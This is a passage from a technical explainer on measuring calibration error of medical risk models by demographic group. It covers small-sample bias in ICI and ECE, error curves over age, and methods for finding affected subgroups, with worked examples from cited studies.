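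Because the ICI averages over people, it gives the most weight to the predicted risks that occur most often. The calibration curve usually comes from local regression (LOESS), which estimates the event rate at each predicted risk mainly from people with similar predictions. The ICI therefore doesn't need the bins that ECE does.

Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, introduced the measure using models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 6,932 patients. They compared it with Emax, the largest distance between the curve and the diagonal. A random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees) was better calibrated than a logistic regression by Emax (0.066 against 0.238) but worse by ICI (0.027 against 0.014). The regression's largest error came at predicted risks that few patients had.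 Austin and Steyerberg also defined E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of the same distances. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that ICI behaves more consistently in tests than Emax or the percentile measures.

ICI has two drawbacks for an audit by group. Like ECE, it does not show whether the model overestimates or underestimates risk. It also tends to overstate the calibration error, especially when the group is small.

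### Why small groups look worse than they are

If group B's predictions were exactly right, at 15%, the observed rate in repeated samples of 100 people would still vary around 15% by chance. The signed errors would average zero. The average absolute error would be positive, however, because a rate 3 points too low and a rate 3 points too high both count as an error of 3. For a perfectly calibrated group, the average absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error. That comes to 2.8 points with 100 people and 0.6 points with 2,000.

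Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding", because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. If the true error is e, the standard error is σ and the estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the average absolute error is

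σ × √(2/π) × exp(−e²/2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For an event rate of 15%, the formula gives these values in percentage points:

| True error | Average absolute error, 100 people | Average absolute error, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Noise inflates the measured absolute error most when the model is right, and hardly at all when the true error is large compared with the noise. Estimates are noisier in small groups, so a small group will tend to show a larger absolute error than a large group with the same true error.

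ECE and ICI make the problem bigger because they drop the sign of the error in each bin or at each point before averaging, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose an auditor sorts a perfectly calibrated group of 100 people into ten bins of ten, with a risk of around 15% in each. The standard error in a bin is about 11 points, so the expected ECE is about 9 points. With 2,000 people in the group, it is about 2 points. ECE also depends on how the auditor makes the bins. *KAISEN* found an average ECE of 0.076 with equally filled bins and 0.069 with equally wide ones, although both gave nearly the same ranking of groups.

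### A gap between skin tones that vanished

A study of skin-cancer detection shows how this bias can create an apparent disparity. In *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs from Brazil. The collection includes skin tone labels for 1,494 images, with about 20 times as many from light-skinned people as from dark-skinned people. Only about 70 images therefore show dark skin, and these are spread over the training, validation and test sets.

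Ricci Lara and colleagues repeated the training and testing on 25 different splits of the data. The network separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in light-skinned and dark-skinned people, but ECE and several other calibration measures were better for light-skinned people, in some cases significantly. When the researchers used random subsets of the light-skinned test images, equal in number to the dark-skinned ones, the differences disappeared.

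A difference can also disappear because differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample. To separate the two explanations, Ricci Lara and colleagues created a million artificial cases with known true probabilities. Even when the scores were perfectly calibrated, ECE was significantly higher on a tenth of the test data than on all of it. The effect shrank as they made the calibration worse, which matches the folding formula. Sample size therefore matters most for recalibrated models, because their remaining errors are small.

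Another kind of measure was more reliable. Ricci Lara and colleagues recalibrated the scores and measured how much the Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) improved. Sample size had no major effect on that improvement.

The study is good evidence that the measured gap came from unequal sample sizes, but weak evidence that the network was well calibrated for dark skin, because a real error could easily have been missed with so few images. Small groups are often scarce in the development data as well, which can make a model actually worse for them. An inflated error measure makes this harder to establish because it shows a gap whether or not one exists.

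### Correcting the bias

The bias in squared errors is easy to correct. On average, a squared estimate equals the squared true error plus the squared standard error, so subtracting the squared standard error removes the bias. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox includes a measure corrected for this bias.

Absolute errors have no such simple formula, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose two approaches. The plug-in method treats the estimated error as the true error, calculates how much folding would inflate it and subtracts that amount. The inversion method searches for the true error that would produce the observed absolute error on average.

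Suppose a group of 100 people with a 15% event rate shows an absolute error of 3 points. The plug-in method reduces it to 2.2 points and the inversion method to 1.2. The plug-in method corrects too little here because it estimates the bias at the observed error, which is inflated, and the bias is smaller there than at the true error. Inversion sets any observed error below 2.8 points to zero, because noise alone would produce an error of that size on average.

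An analyst can apply either method to a whole calibration curve, point by point or globally. Global inversion multiplies every error along the curve by the same factor between 0 and 1. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend it, mainly based on simulations with 250 to 4,000 people. When the model was exactly right and the curve was fitted with LOESS, the uncorrected ICI averaged 2.5 points, although the true value was zero. Global inversion reduced the average to 0.8, while the plug-in methods reduced it to 1.4 or 1.8.

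When the models were miscalibrated, global inversion cut the average bias from 0.9 to 0.2 points. The typical distance between estimate and truth barely fell, from 1.3 points to 1.2, and with another type of smoothed curve it grew by 10%. The correction makes comparisons between large and small groups fairer on average, but it can't add information that a small sample lacks.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues also used GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments with 40,830 patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted one model on 8,830 patients and a poorer one on 500 of these, then tested both on samples of different sizes from the remaining 32,000. The table gives the average ICI over 100 repetitions, in percentage points. The models did not change with the size of the test sample, so a good measure should give each model roughly the same value in every row.

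| Patients in the test | Good model, uncorrected | Good model, global inversion | Poorer model, uncorrected | Poorer model, global inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

For the good model, the uncorrected ICI was three times as large with 500 patients as with 32,000. At 500 patients, a perfectly calibrated model would have had an ICI of 1.20, close to the 1.30 observed. An auditor comparing a minority group of 500 with a majority of 32,000 could have reported a threefold disparity where none existed. After correction, the ratio was still about 1.7. For the poorer model, the bias was much smaller, and the correction removed slightly too much at 500 patients.

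Confidence intervals for ICI have a similar flaw. An average of absolute values is almost never zero, so the usual bootstrap interval excludes zero even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Applying global inversion within each bootstrap round allows some rounds to return zero, so the interval can include zero. Sadatsafavi and colleagues have not yet tested how often these intervals contain the true value.

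### What to report

The signed calibration error directly measures whether a model underestimates a group's risk. It shows the direction of the error, doesn't grow just because the group is small, and has a simple confidence interval. An absolute measure such as ICI is still useful beside it because it can detect errors at different predicted risks that cancel out in the group's average. An auditor who compares ICI or ECE between groups should correct it for sample size, or recompute it on random subsets of the larger group that are the same size as the smaller one, as Ricci Lara and colleagues did.

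Each group's row should also give the number of people, the observed events and the expected events. Readers can then calculate the error, the O:E ratio and an approximate interval, and combine results from several hospitals. If ten hospitals each report 15 events among 100 patients, with 10 expected, together they have 150 events against 100 expected. The combined error is 5 percentage points, with an interval of ±2.2 points, although no single hospital had enough patients to show the error. Ten separate ICI values can't be combined like this because the ICI doesn't show whether predictions were too high or too low.

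The report should also list every group the auditor examined, including those too small to test, and say which ones the auditor chose in advance. A large error in at least one group is more likely to appear by chance when the auditor examines 1,248 groups than when the auditor examines six.

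## How is error that changes with age measured?

Patient records usually list race and sex as categories but age as a number. An auditor who reports calibration error by age group has to choose where to divide the groups, and that choice can change the result. Alternatively, the auditor can estimate the error at every age and plot it as a curve.

### What age bands hide

Suppose a model's calibration error rises by 0.25 percentage points with each year of age, from −4 points at 48 to zero at 64 and +4 points at 80. The population is spread evenly from 48 to 80, so the overall error is zero. One auditor splits the population at 64, and another splits it at 56 and 72.

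| Age | True error | Reported with a cut at 64 | Reported with cuts at 56 and 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −3.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 60 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 70 | +1.5 | +2 | 0 |
| 80 | +4 | +2 | +3 |

Both auditors calculate correctly, but one reports that the model underestimates risk for 70-year-olds, the other reports no error in the band that includes them, and neither finds the 4-point error at age 80. The single cut also makes the error appear to jump by 4 points at age 64, when the true error hardly changes.

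*Fair Enough?* (2023) describes a similar problem in decisions about applicants. People under 30 might fare as well as people over 60, even though those aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) cites a survey that lists treating age as a category as one source of age bias in AI.

Medical researchers still often use age bands. *CA125 and age-based models for ovarian cancer detection in primary care* tested a model that can use a woman's exact age, but split women into two groups at age 50 to compare its performance by age. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* split 77,481 test cases at age 65. Hospitals admitted 56% of the older patients and 31% of the younger ones, so risk probably also varies a good deal within each group.

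Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, came closer to plotting error as a curve over age by comparing predicted with observed risk in five-year age bins. They tested heart-disease models recommended by US, European and British guidelines on data from UK Biobank, a long-running health study. The models tended to overestimate risk, particularly for older people. The 302,670 participants eligible for all three models were probably enough to fit a smooth curve.

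Narrower age bands follow changes in the error more closely, but each contains fewer people. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) points out that no choice of bins for predicted scores can be the best for every data set, and the same is true of age bands.

### Smoothing the errors

Each person's own error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted risk. One such value reveals almost nothing, but the average at a given age is the calibration error at that age. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, write it as

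δ(z) = E[Y − p | Z = z]

This is the expected difference between outcome Y and predicted risk p among people whose characteristic Z, here age, has the value z.

Few people in a data set are exactly 74, so an estimate for that age has to borrow from people a little younger and older. Cleveland and Devlin (1988), in *Locally Weighted Regression*, describe the procedure known as LOESS, a form of local polynomial smoothing. To estimate the error at age a, the analyst takes these steps:

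1. Weight each person by closeness to a. With a bandwidth of h years, the tricube formula gives the weight (1 − (|age − a| ÷ h)³)³, or zero for anyone h or more years away.
2. Fit a straight line or a parabola to the errors against age, choosing the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances from the data.
3. Keep the height of the fitted line or parabola at age a, and discard the rest of it.
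4. Move to the next age and start again.

Joining the heights at each target age gives the curve. With a bandwidth of 10 years, a person two years from the target age has a weight of 0.98, a person five years away 0.67, and a person eight years away 0.12. Because the weights fall gradually with distance, the curve has no jumps.

### The edge of the data

A weighted average of the errors is simpler than a fitted line, and the two often agree in the middle of the age range. They can differ at the oldest age, because everybody else in the window is younger.

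Suppose an audit of the model in the example above has equal numbers of people aged 72, 74, 76, 78 and 80, with observed errors of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 points. With a bandwidth of 10 years, both methods give 3.0 points at age 76, which is correct. At age 80, the weighted average gives 3.3 points and the local line gives the true 4.0.

| Age | Error in points | Tricube weight for age 80 | Share in the weighted average | Share in the local line |
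|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.034 | −0.059 |
| 74 | 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.142 | −0.101 |
| 76 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 0.242 | 0.077 |
| 78 | 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.288 | 0.386 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.295 | 0.697 |

The last two columns show how much each age contributes to the estimate at 80. The average includes smaller errors from younger people, so it comes out too low. The local line gives the youngest people negative shares, because a lower error at 72 makes the line steeper and raises its value at 80. Hastie and Loader show in *Local Regression* (1993) that a local line removes the part of the bias that comes from the slope, however unevenly the data are spread. A local parabola also removes the part that comes from the curve's bend.

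This correction makes the estimate noisier. The local line gives the 80-year-olds 70% of the weight, so a chance error of 2 points in their event rate moves the line by 1.4 points but the average by only 0.6. If the observed error at each of the five ages has a standard error of 2 points, the estimate at age 80 has a standard error of 1.0 points with the average and 1.6 with the line.

Which method is more accurate therefore depends on the amount of data. In this example, at an event rate of 15%, the line has the smaller mean squared error only with more than about 1,200 people at each of the five ages. Hastie and Loader likewise found that either method can be more accurate in small samples, while the line is more accurate in large ones. They still favour local lines for finding the shape of a curve. That preference seems right for an audit, because the average is biased in a predictable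 direction. If a model underestimates risk more and more with age, averaging will understate the problem for the oldest patients.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth controls how much detail the curve shows. With a bandwidth of two years, the curve follows chance variation from one age to the next. With a bandwidth of 40 years, a model that is wrong only for people over 75 may look slightly wrong for everyone over 50.

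Cleveland and Devlin set the span, which is the fraction of people in the data that each local fit uses, rather than a fixed bandwidth in years. With a span of 0.4, each window widens until it holds the nearest 40% of people. They suggest choosing the span with a plot of estimated mean squared error against the flexibility of the curve.

A parabola is a better choice than a straight line if the error is likely to peak at some age and fall again, as long as there are enough people. When Cleveland and Devlin mapped the velocities of a spiral galaxy, parabolas with a span of 0.4 followed the peaks and troughs well. Straight lines could follow them only with a span of about 0.1, which made the surface very noisy.

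At the oldest ages, where there are few people, a span can take in people who are much younger. *Prediction of cardiovascular disease risk in women* tested the PREVENT equations on 3,983 women, of whom only 419 were aged 65 to 79. A curve with a span of 0.4 would use 1,593 women for its estimate at 79, reaching back to about age 50. A span of 0.8 would include women in their late thirties. They would have little weight, but the estimate would depend heavily on the assumption that a single line or parabola fits the whole age range.

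A bandwidth fixed in years avoids this, but the window then holds few people at the oldest ages, so the estimate there is very uncertain. The auditor can end the curve where the data become sparse, or print the number of people at each age below the curve. If only a dozen patients are older than 80, ending the curve at 80 is better than extending it to 90 without showing the uncertainty.

### Confidence bands

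A curve needs a confidence band, usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors at each age. The band widens sharply at the edge of the age range, even when the number of people at each age stays the same. With 100 people per year of age, an event rate of 15%, a bandwidth of 10 years and a local linear fit, the band is about ±1.9 points in the middle of the range and about ±5 points at the oldest age. With only 25 people per year of age, both figures double, so a calibration error of 4 points among the oldest patients could easily go undetected.

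The usual LOESS bands follow Cleveland and Devlin in assuming that errors are normally distributed with the same variance at every age. Calibration data don't meet these assumptions, because each outcome is an event that either happens or doesn't, and its variance depends on the risk. If the risk is 5% at age 50 and 25% at age 80, the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 0.22 at 50 and 0.43 at 80. A band based on a single standard deviation is too wide for the young and too narrow for the old, so an audit of elderly patients would understate its uncertainty. Recomputing the curve on bootstrap samples avoids assuming equal variance.

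Cleveland and Devlin also assume that the curve has no bias. If the bandwidth is too wide, the confidence band surrounds the wrong curve, even if it is narrow. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that common smoothing methods are approximately unbiased except near the ends of the range.

The band also applies to one age at a time, so even for a perfectly calibrated model, the chance that it excludes zero somewhere between ages 30 and 80 is well above 5%. An auditor who finds that the band excludes zero only between 61 and 63 should check the finding in new data.

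### Separate curves by race and sex

A single curve over age can hide opposite errors in men and women, so the auditor should fit a separate curve for each race and sex, and for their combinations if there is enough data. The curves should all use the same bandwidth in years. If each uses a span of 0.4 instead, the window widens wherever a group has fewer people of similar age. A group with few elderly members will then have a flatter curve at the old end, and part of the difference between the curves will come from the smoothing.

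Plotting the difference between two groups' curves, with its own band, compares the groups directly. Checking whether their separate bands overlap is a poor way to compare them, because the bands can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Suppose that at age 70 the error is 4 points for women and 1 point for men, each with a standard error of 1 point. The bands are about 2 to 6 and −1 to 3, so they overlap. But the difference is 3 points with a standard error of 1.4 (the square root of 1² + 1²), so it is about 2.1 standard errors from zero, just over the usual limit of 1.96.

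### What a flat curve can still hide

A curve that stays near zero shows only that the average error is small at every age. Errors at low and high predicted risks can still cancel among people of the same age, and *Peeking into a black box* warns of the same problem within demographic groups. A calibration plot restricted to people aged about 70 would show such errors in that group.

Treatment can also change how a model's error appears to vary with age. If doctors give most people over 70 a drug that prevents many of the events a model predicts, the event rate will fall below the predicted risk. The model will then seem to overestimate risk for older people, even if it correctly predicts what would happen without the drug. Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate the outcome each person would have had untreated, using a model of the outcome and a model of who receives treatment. The estimate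 of average risk is right if either of these models is right, but the method also requires a record of who was treated and of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

### Parabolas and splines

A simpler approach adds age to the equation for the calibration intercept and slope:

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk) + c × age + d × age²

If the model is calibrated, a is 0, b is 1, and c and d are both 0. A single test of whether c and d are both 0 then covers the whole age range, instead of a separate comparison at each age. The confidence bands are narrower than those of a LOESS curve because data from everyone go into estimating the same four numbers.

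The narrow bands are reliable only if the error has the assumed shape. Suppose the true error is zero from age 40 to 70 and then rises steadily to 4 points at 80, with people spread evenly over the ages. The best-fitting parabola gives an error of 0.7 points at 40 and 0.9 at 70, where the true error is zero, and 3.2 at 80, where it is 4. Leaving out the squared term is even riskier, because a straight line would probably not show that a model underestimates risk for the youngest and oldest patients and overestimates it for those in between. *Predicting 3-month prognosis of cerebral venous thrombosis* used only a straight-line age term and its product with the predicted probability. Neither was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the model performs consistently across demographic groups.

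*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) used logistic regression on age to avoid arbitrary age bands, but acknowledges that this method assumes any disparity grows steadily towards either the old or the young.

Splines are more flexible. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic curves that join smoothly at chosen ages, called knots. A restricted cubic spline is also straight beyond the outermost knots, which keeps it from swinging wildly where there are few people. The analyst can put a spline in place of the parabola:

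logit(actual risk) = a + logit(predicted risk) + s(age)

Here s is a smooth curve that is flat at zero if the error does not change with age. A generalized additive model fits it with a penalty for wiggliness, and the size of the penalty can be estimated from the data. The equation is a logistic regression, so it suits outcomes of 0 and 1 and keeps the estimated risks between 0 and 100%.

Splines still require the analyst's judgement, because the analyst must choose knots or a penalty instead of a bandwidth. Hastie and Loader thought it unlikely that either splines or local regression would always perform better. A reasonable approach is to draw a LOESS curve to see the shape, then fit a logistic spline for the estimates and intervals. If the two disagree at age 80, there are probably too few people of that age for either to be reliable there.

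### A check without bands or bandwidths

Neher and Wolfson use a test that needs neither. They sort everyone by age and calculate the share of all observed events and the share of all expected events that fall at or below each age. If the model is calibrated at every age, the two shares rise together. The test statistic is the largest gap between them.

In the earlier example, the model predicted 10% for all 2,000 members of group B, which makes 100 expected events among those under 60 and 100 among those over 60. The younger half had 50 events and the older half 250. By age 60, the running totals have reached 50% of the expected events but only 17% of the observed ones, a gap of 33 percentage points.

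To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the test randomly reassigns people's ages, keeping each person's outcome and prediction together, and recalculates the gap. Neher and Wolfson's analyses repeat this 500 times. Shuffling breaks any link between age and error, so the recalculated gaps show how large a gap chance alone tends to produce.

The test compares shares of events, not numbers of events, so it cannot detect an error that is proportionally the same at every age. A model that predicts half the true risk for everyone would pass. The auditor also needs the overall ratio of observed to expected events, and a curve that shows how large the error is at each age.

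### VCE and VECE

Kelly and Smyth's measures summarize error over age for models that choose a label and attach a confidence to it. The variable-based calibration error, or VCE, at age v is

VCE(v) = |accuracy at age v − average confidence at age v|

The variable-based expected calibration error (VECE) is the VCE averaged over everyone's ages. Kelly and Smyth estimated it from ten age bins with equal numbers of people.

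The main example is a neural network that predicts whether a patient has cardiovascular disease. Of 70,000 patient records, 49,000 were used to train the network, 6,000 to recalibrate its confidence and 15,000 to test it. After recalibration, the ECE was 0.74% and the reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the VECE for age was 2.04%. LOESS curves showed that the model was underconfident by five percentage points or more for some younger patients and significantly overconfident for older ones. At age 45, its predictions were right about 79% of the time and its average confidence was 76%, a VCE of 3 points.

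Ten bins of the test data would hold 1,500 people each. With bins of that size, a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of about 75% would show an average error of about 0.9 points on either measure by chance alone. The ECE of 0.74% is no larger than that, but the VECE of 2.04% is more than twice the chance level. The gap between the two is probably real, though the VECE may somewhat overstate the error by age.

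Kelly and Smyth fitted their curves with local parabolas and spans of 0.8 to 0.9, so each estimate used most of the data. These settings suit a broad trend from young to old, but they could flatten an error confined to a few years of age.

The average error over all ages can also be much smaller than the error at a particular age. In the census income model, after the standard adjustment that ignores age, the VECE for age was 9.59% but the largest VCE at any age was 23.44%. Kelly and Smyth estimated this maximum by smoothing accuracy and confidence separately and taking the widest gap between the curves. They warn that it is hard to estimate in small samples. They also ranked variables by VECE to decide which to plot. Years of education ranked first at 9.95%, followed by age and then weekly working hours at 7.94%.

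The same idea applies to audits of risk scores, with the event rate in place of accuracy and the predicted risk in place of confidence. For the model whose error rises from −4 points at age 48 to +4 at 80, the average absolute error over age is 2 points. Two age bands cut at 64 also give 2 points, but three bands cut at 56 and 72 give 1.5, so the average should be calculated from a smooth curve or many narrow bins.

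Confidence leaves the direction of the error open, whereas a signed curve of observed minus predicted risk shows directly which ages the model underestimates.

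## How are affected groups found when nobody has named them?

An audit by race, sex and age covers only the groups the auditor thought to define. Separate checks by sex and by age missed the errors in the earlier example, where a model underestimated risk for young men and old women and overestimated it for everyone else. An auditor who suspects this pattern can check the four combinations of sex and age, but an audit usually has too many combinations to check them all.

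Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as sex, smoking and diabetes, define 1,160 groups: 20 singly, 180 in pairs and 960 in threes. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, testing each group at the 5% level will produce about 58 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests widens the confidence interval for a group of 100 people with a 15% event rate from ±7 to about ±15 percentage points, so the corrected tests would miss most real errors.

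Searching also exaggerates the errors it finds. Among 1,000 separate groups of 100 people whose true and predicted risks are both 15%, the worst-looking group will typically have an event rate about 12 percentage points above the prediction. Searching one part of the data and measuring the error in another avoids this, but leaves fewer people for each step.

### Testing whether any group is affected

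Feng and colleagues (2024) designed a test that checks whether a model's predicted risk is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance for any group. Because the test gives only a yes-or-no answer, it needs much less data than correcting the model for every affected group. Feng and colleagues ran it on samples of 2,000 to 8,000 people, while multicalibration methods, which adjust a model for many overlapping groups at once, typically need at least tens of thousands.

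The auditor needs each person's characteristics, predicted risk and outcome. A test for underestimated risk has four steps:

1. Use part of the data to train several models that predict each person's error (outcome minus predicted risk) from their characteristics.
2. Apply these error models to the rest of the data, and line people up from the largest predicted underestimate to the smallest.
3. Go down the line with a running total. For each person, subtract the predicted risk and the tolerance from the outcome, multiply the result by the predicted error, and add it to the total.
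4. Record the highest point that the total reaches with any of the error models.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for 2,000 people. That is right for 1,900 of them, but the other 100 have a 30% risk. About 220 events will occur instead of 200, a difference that chance could easily produce. Now suppose an error model ranks the 100 affected people first, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. Ignoring the weights, these 100 people have about 30 events, while the tolerance allows 15. The running total of events minus the number allowed therefore climbs to about 15, when chance would typically move it by less than 4. It then falls by about 5 for every 100 people. The early peak shows that the affected group is small, whereas a total that rises through most of the ranking points to a widespread error.

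To find out how high a peak chance can produce, the auditor simulates new outcomes for the same people many times, setting each person's risk to the predicted risk plus the largest error the tolerance allows. The test reports a problem if the real peak is higher than 95% of the simulated peaks. Like the real peak, each simulated peak is the highest across all the error models and all the points in the line, so the comparison accounts for the search.

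Trying different kinds of error model helps, and trying more of them reduces statistical power only slightly. In simulations, a random forest was poor at finding the errors of another random forest, because the forest being checked had already learned most of what this type of model can learn. A form of logistic regression that includes products of pairs of characteristics did better.

Feng and colleagues tested a random forest that predicted unplanned readmission to a San Francisco hospital within 30 days. Using a tolerance of 5 points, they found that the model overestimated risk. The running total peaked early, so the affected group was probably small. They also tested a neural network that scored online comments for toxicity and found that it underestimated risk, with a running total that rose steadily.

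To find out who is affected, the auditor shuffles one characteristic at a time and measures how far the peak falls. Apart from predicted risk, the most important characteristic in the readmission model was the patient's number of contacts with the hospital. In the toxicity model, it was whether the comment related to Black identities. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2023, Feng and colleagues found that a model of death within one year underestimated risk, and the shuffling pointed to age and predicted risk. Calibration curves by age then showed that the affected patients were those under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. An audit by age band alone could have missed them among the many younger patients at low risk.

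### Age and skin cancer models

In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) applied the test to the winning entry in a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs. The winner combines many neural networks, and they also tested two of these networks separately. Only one of these two uses the patient's age and sex as well as the image. The two data sets contained 10,982 images from the competition and 603 from a New York cancer centre.

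Dominique and colleagues tested three models on two data sets for both overestimated and underestimated risk, and all 12 tests detected an error. These results don't show that the errors were large, because the tolerance was set to zero, so with enough data even a trivial error leads to a rejection.

The ranking of characteristics is more informative. Age ranked directly after the predicted risk in 11 of the 12 tests. In the other test, which looked for overestimated risk on the competition images in the network that takes age as an input, the hospital in Barcelona ranked second. Dominique and colleagues suggest that including patient details in training may help limit age-related overestimation, but comparing two networks can't establish this.

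A high rank for age means that age helps to locate the errors, but the auditor still has to plot the error over age to see which ages have their risk underestimated, and by how much. Skin tone did not rank high, but the New York data could hardly have shown a problem with dark skin. They included 22 images of skin type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, three of them melanomas, and none of the two darkest types. Dominique and colleagues also warn that the test may miss errors in small combined groups, such as older women with darker skin.

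### Splitting people by where the errors are

The Feng test gives the auditor a list of characteristics, while Neher and Wolfson's "unfairness tree" produces groups that can be described in words. The tree uses the same statistic they use to check calibration over age, the largest gap between the running shares of observed and expected events. Its inputs are predictions, outcomes and any characteristics the auditor wants to examine, whether or not the model uses them.

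The algorithm first calculates the gap for every characteristic. The shuffling test described for age then gives each gap a p-value. The algorithm selects the characteristic with the smallest p-value, as long as that is below 5% after a Bonferroni correction for the number of characteristics. It looks for the best place to cut only after it has selected the characteristic. Choosing both together would favour age over sex, because age offers many more places to cut and so more chances of a large gap. The algorithm then repeats the process on each side of the cut and stops when no characteristic passes the test or the tree is five levels deep.

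In the earlier example of 10,000 people who all have a predicted risk of 10%, group A accounts for 80% of the expected events but only 70% of the observed ones. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 1 point, so this 10-point gap is unusually large. Suppose the algorithm separates A from B. Splitting B at age 60 gives a 33-point gap between the expected and observed shares of events, so the algorithm makes that split next. This separates out the older members of B, whose risk the model underestimates by 15 percentage points.

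A serious weakness of the method is that it misses errors that cancel out within every single characteristic. In the example of the young men and old women, if everyone has the same predicted risk, men have half of the expected events and half of the observed ones, and so do women, the young and the old. Every gap is zero, so the algorithm stops before the first cut. It can find a combination only if at least one characteristic shows a gap by itself. The Feng test can detect this pattern because some of its error models include products of characteristics.

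Neher and Wolfson's simulations also suggest that combinations of characteristics are hard to find. They generated 500 data sets of 1,000 people for each scenario, raised the predictions for people with either of two characteristics, and raised them further for people with both.

| Size of the planted error | Trees with any split | Trees that found a true characteristic | Trees that found the combination |
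|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | – | – |
| Small | 11.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 35.8% | 24.6% | 2.4% |
| Large | 94.0% | 92.4% | 29.2% |

The false-alarm rate was 4.8%, close to the intended 5%. When the error was large, the tree nearly always found at least one of the right characteristics but found the full combination less than a third of the time. Results improved with larger samples.

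### Errors in heart-attack models

Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments, who had received one of two clot-dissolving drugs, streptokinase or tPA. They fitted six models of death within 30 days on 20% of the patients, searched for affected groups in another 60% and kept the last 20% to check the results. To stop the difference between the drugs from distorting the errors, they estimated each patient's outcome on streptokinase. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, these estimates are more trustworthy than they would be with routine hospital records.

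All six models discriminated about equally well, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, and their overall calibration was generally good. But the trees found groups whose risk was substantially underestimated or overestimated. A model with 17 predictors underestimated risk in 5,013 patients from outside the United States whose chest pain had taken more than an hour to ease and who had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk in 5,993 US patients defined by the location of the heart attack and the absence of severe heart failure. Most of the groups were defined by three or more characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would not have described them.

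Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class (a grade of heart failure after a heart attack) came up repeatedly across the models. The two models that used only age and Killip class tended to have larger errors than those with more predictors.

The groups' errors were similar in the patients Neher and Wolfson had held out, particularly after they dropped groups of fewer than 50 people, which is good evidence that the search did not just pick up noise. The size of each error is less certain because the algorithm chose the groups for their large errors, so an auditor should quote a group's error from the held-out patients. Neher and Wolfson call the estimates exploratory, and the 5% limit on false alarms applies to each cut, not to whether a particular characteristic appears somewhere in a finished tree.

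### Grouping people by what predicts the outcome

Modenesi and colleagues group people who are similar in the characteristics that predict the outcome, without looking at the model's errors. The same groups, which they call pockets, can therefore be used to audit several models, including commercial ones whose workings are secret.

They divide the data at random into 40% for fitting models, 30% for discovering pockets and 30% for the audit. If patients come from many hospitals, all patients from the same hospital go into the same part. On the discovery data, they train a random forest of 200 trees to predict the outcome. Each tree uses a series of questions to sort people into end points called leaves, and people who share a leaf in many trees are similar in ways that matter for the outcome. An algorithm links each person to about 30 of the most similar others and divides the resulting network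 into communities, which are the pockets. Each person in the audit data joins the pocket they most resemble, or none if the match is too weak.

A forest can obscure an error that follows one strong predictor. Modenesi and colleagues therefore build a second set of pockets. They weight each characteristic by its coefficient in a regression of the outcome, then cluster people on the weighted values. Their "combined audit" uses both sets and flags a person's pocket if either set shows an error.

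The analyst reports the calibration error in each pocket with simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that all of them should contain their true values at once in about 95% of audits. To set the width, the analyst gives the errors random weights, which simulates data in which no pocket has an error. Patients from the same hospital share a weight because their outcomes may be related. In each of 4,999 rounds, the analyst divides every pocket's estimated error by its standard error and records the largest result. The analyst then uses a high percentile of these results instead of the usual 1.96 in every interval.

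A pocket with too little data stays in the report, marked as untested. Testing one generally requires at least 100 people in each group being compared, and at least 10 expected events and 10 expected non-events.

### Where pockets work and where they fail

Modenesi and colleagues added errors to simulated data and compared the combined audit with other ways of grouping people, including ordinary clustering, bins of predicted risk and groups learned from the model's errors. They scored each method on the share of affected people it flagged and the share of flagged people who were affected.

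| Planted error | Scenarios | Combined audit better than the alternatives | No clear difference | Worse than at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one demographic group | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| In everyone in a region, smaller size | 15 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| In everyone in a region, larger size | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

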